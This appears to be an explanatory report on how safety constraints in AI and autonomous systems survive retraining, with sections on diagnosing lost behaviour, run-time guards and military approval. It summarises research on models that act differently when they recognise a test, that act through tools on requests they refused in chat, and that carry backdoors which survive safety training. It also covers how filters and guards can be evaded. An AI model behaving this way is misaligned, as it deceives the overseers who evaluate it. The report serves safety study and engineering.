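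A before-and-after comparison is most reliable if both versions of a model are equally likely to identify the questions as a test. Kaplan's original Qwen model mentioned being tested in its answers to 11 to 15 per cent of questions, and so did the versions trained on medical advice. After training on risky financial advice, the figure was 34 per cent. Testers can count these remarks in both versions and treat a large rise as a reason to doubt an improvement in safety. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that mentioned being tested so often that an outside evaluator declined to assess its alignment. Test cases taken from real use, with private details removed, should be harder to identify as tests than invented ones.

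### Testing under the conditions of use

A model that passes a test under one set of conditions may fail it under another. Kaplan trained versions of Qwen on 6,000 medical answers, some of them subtly harmful, and tested each version with its reasoning switched on and off. The table compares these versions with one trained only on correct answers. A negative change means more self-interested answers.

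| Harmful share of the training data | Self-interest score, reasoning on | Self-interest score, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the 75 per cent version would have passed almost any test. If an operator had later switched reasoning off to save money, the model would have given harmful answers to 42 per cent of medical questions. Testers should therefore test the model with reasoning on and with it off if anyone might use both settings.

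A model that refuses a request in conversation may also still act on it when given tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models harmful requests in chat, then matching requests with software tools for tasks such as retrieving patient records or changing grades. The models used a tool in a forbidden way for between 10 and 52 per cent of the requests they had refused in chat. The tool versions named specific tools, so the wording may explain part of the gap. However, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in how models refuse appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. If the hospital's chatbot can open records, the test should log which ones it opens as well as what it tells the user.

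Users may also be able to change settings such as temperature. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found slightly more harmful answers from fine-tuned Llama models at higher temperatures, and recommends testing every setting that users can reach, including extreme combinations. It also found that safety scores varied between models trained on the same data with different random seeds. A passing result therefore applies only to the weights that were tested, and a team has to test again each time it repeats the training.

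## Finding out whether lost behaviour is hidden or erased, and restoring it

When a retrained model fails a test that the old version passed, the behaviour may be hidden or erased, and the test cannot show which. A hidden behaviour is still stored in the weights and returns after a different prompt or brief retraining, perhaps on only a handful of examples. The model has to learn an erased behaviour again, which may take much of the original training.

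### Facts that came back

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a language model on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then on questions about the same people. When they next trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 training steps.

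To find out whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues saved copies of the model throughout training. They trained each copy on half of the old questions for one epoch and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps got nearly 100 per cent of the held-out questions right, and a copy from the end of training got 96 per cent. The training half did not contain the held-out answers, so the model must have kept almost all the facts. The researchers concluded that the early steps had mostly undone what the model had learned about answering the questions.

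They also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an obedient assistant. The model went from refusing every harmful test request to refusing none. Training it on ten refusals by the original model brought the refusal rate back to about 99 per cent. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes a similar repair with a single example, chosen from 10,000 candidates.

Fast recovery suggests that a lost behaviour was hidden rather than erased, but this evidence is weaker for refusals than for birthdays. A model with no refusal training might learn to refuse from the same ten examples, whereas it couldn't work out one person's birthday from other people's.

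### What hides the knowledge

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) investigated what makes stored facts inaccessible and whether further training on new data alone can bring them back. They also used invented people, but randomly split the possible answers to each question into two halves, one for the people in group A and the other for those in group B. Once the model had learned both groups' answers, they trained it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

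Recall of group A fell sharply to 12 per cent, partly recovered even though group A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly, without the sharp fall.

A small example shows how a fact can be hidden. Suppose the halves are French and American cities, and the model scores the possible hometowns of someone from Lyon as Lyon 6, Nice 3 and Boston 2. Training on new people who all come from American cities raises the score of every American city by 5, even for questions about the original people. Boston now has the highest score, 7, but Lyon still scores higher than Nice. Subtracting 5 from each American city's score would restore the right answer. At the lowest point in the experiment, the right answer still ranked first within its own half for 86 per cent of group A's facts.

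The shift happens because questions about hometowns are phrased alike and depend on many of the same weights. Early in the new training, the errors are alike too, since the model spreads its guesses over both halves when every right answer is in one. In a simplified model, each step moves the internal state for every old fact by approximately

−learning rate × α × average error on the new facts

where α is the share of structure that all the questions have in common. This resembles the interference formula in the first section, with α in place of the dot product.

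The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step in language models that rescales the internal state to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a larger common shift shrinks whatever distinguishes one person from another. This does no harm until the model has learned about the new people individually. The shift then makes the right answers harder to produce, so training reverses it, which also makes the old facts accessible again. In the simplified model, removing normalisation made the collapse permanent.

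Training also makes small changes specific to each old fact, and these accumulate without reversing. Palit and colleagues tested this account by subtracting the common shift from the trained model's scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

They then tried OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model trained on real text, and tracked 422 facts, 87 per cent of which it recalled at the start. They trained it on either invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, or real products and their manufacturers. At several points they also copied the model and removed part of the change that training had made to its weights. The change to each matrix of weights is a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row, and they removed the strongest pattern. The table shows the percentage of facts recalled.

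| New facts | Training step | Old facts | Old facts after the edit | New facts | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect on recall of the old facts. The edit made the model lose many of its new facts, but it did more than reverse the training, because at the same level of new knowledge, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one had.

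Training on new data alone can reveal hidden facts, but only under some conditions. Recall of the old facts partly recovered with the invented people but kept falling with the real products. Palit and colleagues' explanation is that a car's name hints at a carmaker, so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it. However, they tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of facts also differed in other ways. Most retraining data has regularities like those of the products, so continuing to train and hoping for a recovery is a poor plan.

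### How long a loss stays hidden

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* describes how hidden behaviour can later be erased. The researchers trained models on an artificial grammar, then on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in the text they produced, but could still interpret text that used them for far longer. That ability eventually faded too, as random variation between training batches slowly moved the weights.

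The time until the behaviour disappeared was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until the underlying ability faded was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a third would therefore make the behaviour last three times as long and the ability nine times as long. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their old values could delay or prevent the loss of the ability, but it did not stop the behaviour from disappearing.

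A model trained on English and French showed the same pattern after further training on English alone. Its French output stopped well before step 100. If French returned to the training data before about step 100, the model recovered it immediately, but if French returned later, the model relearned it much less well. Saving copies during retraining is therefore useful, because an early copy may be much easier to repair than the final one.

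*Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes checking for hidden losses every 100 steps during training. Each check measures how well the model's outputs match the right answers to old tasks and how far its internal activity has changed. Poor outputs with little internal change indicate a hidden loss. Wang reports that the method correctly identified the type of loss in 86.2 to 90.6 per cent of cases, and that 50 to 100 examples repaired 94 to 96 per cent of hidden losses.

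These results come from two text-classification datasets, and the thresholds may need adjusting for other models. Hidden loss is also defined using much the same measurements as the detector uses, which could make the detector seem more accurate than it is. In Palit and colleagues' experiment, the model's average internal state changed a lot even though the model retained the facts, so a large internal change does not prove erasure. An alarm during training is a good reason to pause and run a proper diagnosis.

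### How to diagnose a loss

A team should diagnose a loss on copies of the retrained model, because the test itself changes the weights.

1. Vary the prompt. Ask for the behaviour in other words, formats and languages, and in the layout of the original training data if anyone knows it. Palit and colleagues cite work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), who restored lost abilities in language models with a different prompt.
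2. Divide the old examples into two sets, so that learning one does not reveal the answers to the other. Retrain a copy briefly on one set, trying several learning rates.
3. Test the copy on the held-out set.
4. Give the same brief training to a model that never learned the behaviour, and to the original version. Test both on the held-out set.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, explain why the comparison in step 4 is necessary. Researchers often measure how quickly a model relearns something, but without a baseline they cannot tell whether the knowledge was hidden or just easy to learn.

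Deeb and Roger studied methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. One of their datasets consisted of questions about the years of 20th-century events, which are hard to guess from one another. After applying each removal method, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. For knowledge from the original training, this recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the untouched model reached after the same retraining, which suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than erased it.

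That ratio slightly overstates how much survived, because guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. Subtracting the comparison model's score corrects for this:

share still stored ≈ (retrained copy − comparison model) ÷ (original − comparison model)

Suppose a hospital's assistant answered 90 per cent of questions about maximum doses correctly before it was retrained to book appointments, and now answers 30 per cent correctly. After practice on half of the drugs, a copy of the retrained assistant gets 80 per cent right on the other half. With the same practice, a model that never learned the doses gets 20 per cent, and the original assistant still gets 90. The copy beats the model that never learned the doses by 60 points, and the original beats it by 70, so about 86 per cent (60 ÷ 70) of the knowledge is still stored. The hospital can therefore expect to restore the answers with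 little retraining.

| Result | What it implies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A different prompt brings the behaviour back | The loss is hidden, but users who phrase things in the usual way still meet it | Retrain on the usual wording |
| The copy recovers on held-out cases and the comparison model does not | The loss is mostly hidden | Retrain briefly on old examples |
| Both recover equally well | The practice taught the behaviour, so the test cannot show whether any of it survived | Retrain, then test the exceptions to the rule separately |
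| The copy recovers only on the cases it practised | The loss is probably erased, though longer training might still reveal something | Return to the earlier version, or repeat the retraining with replay |

The third result is likely for refusals and other simple rules. A company that only wants the refusals back hardly needs to know whether they were hidden or erased, because restoring them takes equally little training either way. But a few examples may not fully restore a rule with many exceptions. Ten examples may teach a hospital's chatbot to withhold patients' records without teaching it which staff may see them.

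### Hidden constraints and persistent faults

Losing a skill is an inconvenience, and if the skill is only hidden, it can be restored with little training. A hidden constraint is more serious because it gives no protection until it is restored. If a chatbot reveals a patient's record, the patient's privacy is violated even if ten training examples would have prevented it. Whoever approves a retrained system should therefore judge constraints by what the system does in use, and treat evidence that a constraint is hidden only as information about how much retraining it needs.

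Unwanted behaviour can also remain in the weights after training meant to remove it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) on models that had learned to misbehave only in particular circumstances. The behaviour could survive standard safety training, including training against examples designed to provoke it. Sometimes that training made the models better at hiding it.

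In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found something similar in models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Further training on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation brought misaligned answers close to zero on the standard questions. Misaligned answers were also rare on questions that resembled the insecure-code data, but about ten times as common as on the standard questions.

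Mixing good data into the original training had a similar limitation. In the persona study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, misalignment appeared only when insecure code dominated the mixture. But Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment in models trained on mixtures with only 5 per cent insecure code, when the prompts resembled that code. This suggests that a small share of bad data is riskier than the earlier result implied. After corrective training, testers should therefore keep using prompts in the format of the faulty data, even if the model shows no misalignment on the ordinary test set.

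### Comparing the repairs

The most direct way to restore hidden behaviour is to retrain the system on old examples. In experiments by Ung and colleagues, a small share of the original data was enough. Like replay, this retraining covers only the behaviour in its examples, and because it is further training, it can make the system lose other behaviour.

Merging the fine-tuned weights with the old ones needs no examples. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) compared merging with a more selective method on two models, with three and four billion weights, each fine-tuned on seven tasks. They tested nine other abilities before and after each fine-tuning run. Of the 126 results, 30 got worse by at least three points and 55 improved by at least that much. One model's score in school mathematics fell from 93.0 to 1.1 per cent after medical training.

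Averaging the old and new weights repaired 76 per cent of the damage on average, but kept only 56 per cent of the accidental improvements. Abro and Tahir's method, DG-Hard, breaks the change in each table of weights into the same kind of simple patterns that Palit and colleagues used. It keeps the patterns whose strength is above a cut-off, which is about 2.9 times the median for a square table, and discards the rest as noise. DG-Hard repaired 81 per cent of the damage and kept 73 per cent of the improvements. Both methods kept about 97 per cent of the accuracy on the new task.

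DG-Hard also restored some refusals without using any safety examples. After Llama learned a common-sense reasoning task, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 88.0 to 75.5 per cent, and the repair raised it to 84.0. But a repair that helps on average can still weaken a particular constraint. Medical training had raised the other model's refusal rate from 95.0 to 99.5 per cent, and the repair lowered it to 91.5, below where it started.

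Abro and Tahir discard the weak patterns and keep the strong ones, while Palit and colleagues recovered old facts by removing the strongest. The two methods may correct different damage, since the strongest pattern carries the common shift that hides facts early in training, and the weak ones may carry the random drift that slowly erases abilities. Nobody has tested this explanation by applying both edits to the same models, so an engineer who tries either should measure the result for each constraint.

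*HyperRepair* (2026) freezes the fine-tuned weights and adds a separate pathway that corrects the output. Switching the pathway off restores the fine-tuned model's exact predictions, so a failed repair is easy to undo.

Rolling back to the stored earlier version is the only one of these repairs that restores all the old behaviour, including constraints that nobody listed. It also removes any fault that the retraining introduced, whereas corrective training may only hide it. OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update within days when the model began flattering users. But rolling back loses all of the new skill, along with any other improvements made since the earlier version. If a hospital has since changed its dosing rules, the old version will still give the old doses.

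Rolling back works only if someone has kept the old version's weights, settings, standing instructions and surrounding software. Before retraining, an organisation that uses a provider's fine-tuning service should find out how long the provider will keep the old version available.

If a constraint's failure could hurt someone, the safest order is to roll back the model immediately, diagnose the loss on a copy of the retrained version, and then either repair that copy or repeat the retraining with replay. A repaired model needs the full before-and-after test again, on fresh cases.

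## Holding constraints outside the part that learns

Testing cannot show that every constraint will hold. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard for commercial aircraft, where a failure counts as extremely improbable at about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a failure to support that rate. A single aircraft would take more than 300,000 years to fly them, and if it had a learned controller, the manufacturer would have to restart the count after every retraining.

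Engineers avoid this problem by moving the constraint into a run-time guard, a separate component that checks the learned part's output while the system is in use. Retraining the learned part does not change the guard. Aviation engineers call the approach run-time assurance, and it usually works like this:

1. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes a command.
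2. A monitor checks whether the aircraft could still stay within a fixed limit after carrying out the command.
3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it could not, a simple backup controller takes over and steers the aircraft away from the limit.

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a tight turn over Arizona. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS compared the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, so the reason for the dive didn't matter. A guard outside a neural network can supervise it in the same way, however retraining has changed the network.

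### When the backup has to take over

A system can be within its limit but already unable to avoid crossing it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but cannot stop in time. A guard therefore has to act while the system can still recover.

Suppose a drone must stay above 500 metres and is descending at 100 metres per second. The backup controller needs half a second to start the recovery, which then slows the descent by 20 metres per second every second. The backup must take over at a height of

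floor + speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The drone falls 100 × 0.5 = 50 metres before the recovery starts, and another 100² ÷ (2 × 20) = 250 metres before it stops descending. The takeover height is therefore 500 + 50 + 250 = 800 metres.

The learned controller's weights do not appear in this formula, so the answer would still be 800 metres if an engineer retrained the controller for a new mission or even ruined it. However, the calculation assumes that the speed stays the same during the half-second delay. If the learned controller could accelerate the descent at 20 metres per second squared during that time, the drone would reach 110 metres per second, and the backup would have to take over at 855 metres. The designer therefore has to allow for the worst command the controller could give.

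Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not need to verify the guard again when they change the primary controller. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) provides a framework for using such guards with functions that are too complex to assure at the design stage. But a guard usually follows fixed rules, and it can fail in a new use, as the Patriot's software did. The table shows how the takeover height changes if a heavy load halves the drone's deceleration.

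| Descent speed | Takeover height, unloaded | Takeover height, loaded |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 588 m | 650 m |
| 100 m/s | 800 m | 1,050 m |
| 200 m/s | 1,600 m | 2,600 m |

If the operator adds the load without updating the guard, the backup will still take over at 800 metres when the drone descends at 100 metres per second. The drone will then fall to 250 metres, half the permitted minimum, even though nobody has retrained anything.

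### Taking over gradually

Sudden switches between controllers can wear out equipment and alarm passengers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes alternatives, including a filtering guard that makes small changes to commands and a latched guard that keeps control until the system meets a set condition.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a guard that blends the two sets of commands:

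command sent = (1 − b) × pilot's command + b × backup's command

The backup's share of control, b, is e^(−k × margin). The margin is how close the aircraft would come to the limit if the backup took over immediately, and k sets how quickly control shifts from the pilot to the backup as the margin shrinks. With k at 0.01 per metre, for example, the backup's share is 5 per cent at a margin of 300 metres, 37 per cent at 100 metres and 100 per cent at zero.

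The guard ran on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. In five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The guard kept the aircraft above its floor of 18,700 feet and out of forbidden airspace. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in more complicated ways than the guard's model predicted. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot kept pushing against them.

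These flights did not test the guard with a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation that combined a neural network controller, trained by reinforcement learning, with a related guard to steer the simulated X-62A away from another aircraft.

### Changing the learned pilot on the X-62A

The Air Force has also flown the real X-62A with learned controllers. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, they disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and give control to a human safety pilot. The Test Pilot School upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run neural networks, but left the safety trips unchanged.

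According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, learned pilots controlled the X-62A in 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Engineers could switch between the learned pilots in minutes. An official on one of the two programmes involved said the team could update its learned pilots using flight data and fly them again within hours. The official said the design of the safety trips was key to this speed.

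The other programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, later staged the first dogfights between a learned pilot and a human one. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an official account, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. Safety pilots could disconnect the learned pilot at any time but never had to during the dogfights. The team uploaded changes while the aircraft waited to take off and switched between versions in flight, as an officer explains in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024).

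Later tests continued in the same way. In 2025, crews practising missile evasion chose among at least five learned pilots on a tablet, according to Aerospace America. One of these pilots turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, so the crew floated out of their seats. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the school added a learned pilot from an outside developer and tested new rules to keep such pilots within limits set by the user.

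This is good evidence that an unchanged guard lets engineers modify a learned controller quickly and often. It is weaker evidence that the guard would contain a controller that had forgotten something important, because the official accounts do not include figures on how often the safety trips activated, and the aircraft always had a human crew.

The safety trips protect the aircraft, but pilots in a practice dogfight must also follow other rules. The school's commandant told Defense One that trusting a machine-learned pilot meant knowing that it followed those rules. The commandant also said that some of its behaviour had differed from what the team expected. Not all of these rules can be expressed as limits on speed or g-force.

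### Shields in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a similar guard a shield. It specifies which actions are allowed in each situation. Under the definition in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an allowed action always goes ahead, and the system replaces a forbidden action with an allowed one, such as the best remaining choice.

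A shield can work during training as well as in use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this with a simulated character that must cross slippery ground beside lava. A program calculates the risk of every action from a model of the environment, and the shield blocks the unsafe ones at every training step. The character can then learn to reach its goal without having to learn by trial and error how to avoid danger.

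A character that trained behind a shield may never have learned to avoid lava, so it may walk into lava if someone removes the shield. The shield therefore has to stay in place during later retraining and use.

Some shields also learn. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* changes continuously as new data arrives, so the constraint is no longer entirely outside the part that learns. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) reduces the risk this creates by using one set of data to expand the shield's safe region and another to certify the result. A team that updates a learned shield should test it as carefully as a retrained controller.

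### Constraints that need a recogniser

A guard can enforce only what its designers can state precisely and its sensors can detect. A rule like "stay above 500 metres" needs an altimeter, while "do not strike a hospital" needs a way to recognise hospitals, usually a neural network trained on images.

If engineers retrain that network for the new task, the guard can stop protecting some hospitals even though its code hasn't changed, as with the earlier rule about ambulances. They can prevent this by giving the guard its own frozen copy of the network. But because that copy is not retrained, it does not adapt to new surroundings. If it was trained on pictures of large city hospitals, it may not recognise a field hospital in tents.

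A simpler sensor is sometimes enough if the constraint is restated. For example, forbidding strikes within a zone around each hospital on a list requires only the hospitals' coordinates, satellite navigation and someone to keep the list up to date. This does not protect a hospital that is missing from the list, so the guard could also block a strike whenever the frozen network detects a hospital.

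Simple sensors can fail too. On 7 October 2008, one of three units supplying flight data on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, began sending false values. Two minutes later the flight computers pitched the nose down, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers, according to the official Australian investigation report, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011). Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* explains that the false data indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, a sudden loss of lift, so the computers' automatic protection lowered the nose, although the pilot tried to counter it.

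A guard that can override a pilot therefore needs checks on its own inputs. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that incoming values are reasonable. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed.

### When a guard blocks the right action

The 500-metre floor in the drone example would also prevent the drone from landing. Its designers would have to add an exception for landings and make sure it did not apply at other times.

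The requirements for Auto GCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, put doing no harm first, avoiding interference second and preventing collisions third. The system does not act during landings or aerial refuelling, and pilots can reduce its safety margins or switch it off. The order makes sense because pilots who switch the system off lose its protection altogether, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead them to do so.

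To find out how early a recovery could begin without being a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that it could begin less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 100 metres per second this is 150 metres, so by the same standard the drone's backup should take over between 950 and 800 metres.

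Retraining can make even a well-designed guard intrusive. Suppose the drone's learned controller used to level out at 1,200 metres but now keeps diving until the backup takes over. The drone never drops below the floor, so a test that counts only violations would miss the change, but the guard constantly interrupts the mission. Operators should compare the number of interventions before and after retraining. A sharp rise suggests that the controller has become less likely to level out in time on its own and now depends on the guard. Hobbs and colleagues stress that a guard does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

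### Filters and instructions for language models

Few of a chatbot's constraints can be expressed as a number like 500 metres, but developers can still put some of them outside the model.

| Where the constraint is | How it works | What retraining the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Ordinary software decides which records and tools the model can reach | It cannot change the controls, but it can put protected information into the weights if the training data contains any |
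| Input filter | A separate program checks each request before the model receives it | It cannot change the filter, but the new task may bring requests that the filter handles badly |
| Output filter | A separate program checks each reply before the user sees it | It cannot change the filter, but it can change the replies to a form that the filter misreads |
| Standing instructions | The software puts written rules before every conversation | It can make the model less likely to follow them, although the text stays the same |

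Access controls are the closest equivalent to the altitude floor. If a hospital's software fetches a patient's record only when the user has logged in as clinical staff, the chatbot cannot reveal that record to anyone else, even if it has forgotten every privacy rule. This protection fails if the hospital has retrained the chatbot on patients' records, because it may then be able to reproduce them without fetching them.

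Filters are less reliable, because many of them are neural networks that make their own mistakes. Suppose a chatbot answers 1 per cent of harmful requests and an output filter misses 5 per cent of harmful answers. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, users receive harmful answers to 0.05 per cent of harmful requests. If retraining raises the chatbot's rate to 20 per cent, that figure rises to 1 per cent. The filter still stops most harmful answers, but users receive 20 times as many as before. A reliable altitude guard, by contrast, keeps the drone above the floor however badly its controller flies.

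Standing instructions are the weakest of these protections against forgetting, because retraining can make a model worse at following instructions, as it did in the experiments by Joshi and colleagues. An organisation that relies on them should therefore check after every retraining that the model still follows them.

Protection outside the model is also easy to remove. When FitzGerald and colleagues put their veterans' questions to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, 12.8 per cent of the replies were blank, presumably because of a run-time guard. They counted blank replies separately from refusals because such guards are much easier to change or remove than a model's own behaviour. Someone who downloads a model's weights may not get the developer's filters.

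If breaking a constraint could kill people, an organisation should train the model to follow it and also enforce it with a guard. Testers need to check the model with the guard switched off, in a simulator or another safe setting, because a working guard can hide that the model has forgotten the constraint.

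## Approving a retrained military system

Before anyone tests a retrained military system, someone has to decide which old constraints it should keep. Some of the changes a before-and-after test finds may be the purpose of the retraining. An army that adapts a commercial chatbot for its planning staff will want the chatbot to stop refusing questions about artillery, but should not want it to start helping an officer hide civilian deaths from investigators. A single refusal score would count both changes the same way.

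### Which constraints should survive

Soldiers ask about killing people as part of their job, and a refusal can delay them when time is short. Commercial developers train models to refuse requests with the general public in mind, and most of the public has no lawful reason to plan an air strike. EdgeRunner AI removed refusals from its military models because it considered soldiers' questions legitimate.

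Supporters of fewer refusals also argue that the armed forces, which answer to elected leaders, should set the limits, not a software company. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked to use the chatbot for "all lawful uses", which would prevent OpenAI from adding its own restrictions.

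The first argument for keeping limits is that people under pressure make mistakes and sometimes commit crimes, and a refusal from the system gives them a reason to stop and check. Mistakes can also harm the force that makes them. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weakening safeguards on autonomous weapons risks friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that the United States could lose access to bases and airspace in allied countries because of such incidents. Gallego added that the possible loss of access gives adversaries a motive to trick hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident.

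"All lawful uses" does not settle which refusals to remove. Whether a strike is lawful can depend on how many civilians are nearby and how much the target matters, and a chatbot often has neither fact. Testers cannot check a model against the word "lawful" until somebody has turned it into cases. For a planning assistant, the list might begin like this:

| Old behaviour | Decision | What testers should find afterwards |
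|---|---|---|
| Refuses to explain how a weapon works | Remove | It answers nearly all such questions |
| Refuses to help conceal civilian deaths | Keep | It refuses at least as often as before |
| Refuses to rank targets for attack | Allow for targeting staff only | It answers them and refuses everyone else |
| Admits when it does not know where a unit is | Keep | It admits this at least as often as before |

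Commanders and military lawyers should make these decisions, since the engineers who train the system have no authority to make them. The third row would be safer if implemented as an access control outside the model.

### The "minimal refusal rates" contract text

In July 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon. The news site The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of documents on these deals by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Biddle (2026) describes the documents, including one about refusals, in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

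According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), an expanded version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The text did not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

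An OpenAI spokesperson said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft proposed by the department, that OpenAI rejected the wording, and that the signed contract omits it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version numbered P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the text with the phrase was the signed contract. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and days later said the text was not the final version. The section with the same heading is blacked out in the contract for classified networks that OpenAI signed on 27 February.

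Agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and both denials are specific, but only an unredacted contract would settle what OpenAI agreed to. OpenAI itself says, however, that the Pentagon asked for the wording.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. Khlaaf criticised removing refusals, but also objected to private companies deciding what limits apply in war and considers that a duty of states.

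Anthropic says its deal for classified networks collapsed because the Pentagon would not accept contractual bans on using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The administration then designated the company a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge overturned the designation in August 2026.

Even if such a model rarely refuses requests, filters and other controls outside its weights could still limit its use. OpenAI says its agreement restricts the models to cloud servers, keeps the company's own safety software running and involves OpenAI staff with security clearances. But The Intercept interprets the agreement as ultimately permitting any use the government considers legal.

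### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

A target for the overall refusal rate counts the refusals an army wants to remove together with those it wants to keep. Suppose testers give the planning assistant 980 lawful requests and 20 unlawful ones. The original refuses 300 of the lawful requests and all 20 unlawful ones, a rate of 32 per cent. After retraining, the assistant refuses only ten requests, or 1 per cent. If those ten are all unlawful, it now accepts half of the unlawful requests, and if they are all lawful, it accepts every unlawful request.

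A contract could avoid this by setting two targets, such as refusing at most 1 per cent of lawful requests and answering at most 1 per cent of unlawful ones. Twenty unlawful requests are too few to test the second target. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the system would have to refuse about 300 unlawful requests in a row to show that it meets the target.

When someone removes a constraint on purpose, a named person can take responsibility for the decision, and testers can check whether the training removed more than that person approved. Nobody takes responsibility for an accidental loss, because nobody chose it. Removing one constraint on purpose can also weaken others by accident. For example, training a model to answer questions about explosives may weaken its refusals on other subjects.

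The approver should sign the list of intended changes before training begins, and treat the loss of any constraint not on the list as a fault. Otherwise, a team that discovers a lost constraint just before a deadline can decide that the loss was intentional.

### What the US directive requires after a change

The main US policy is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

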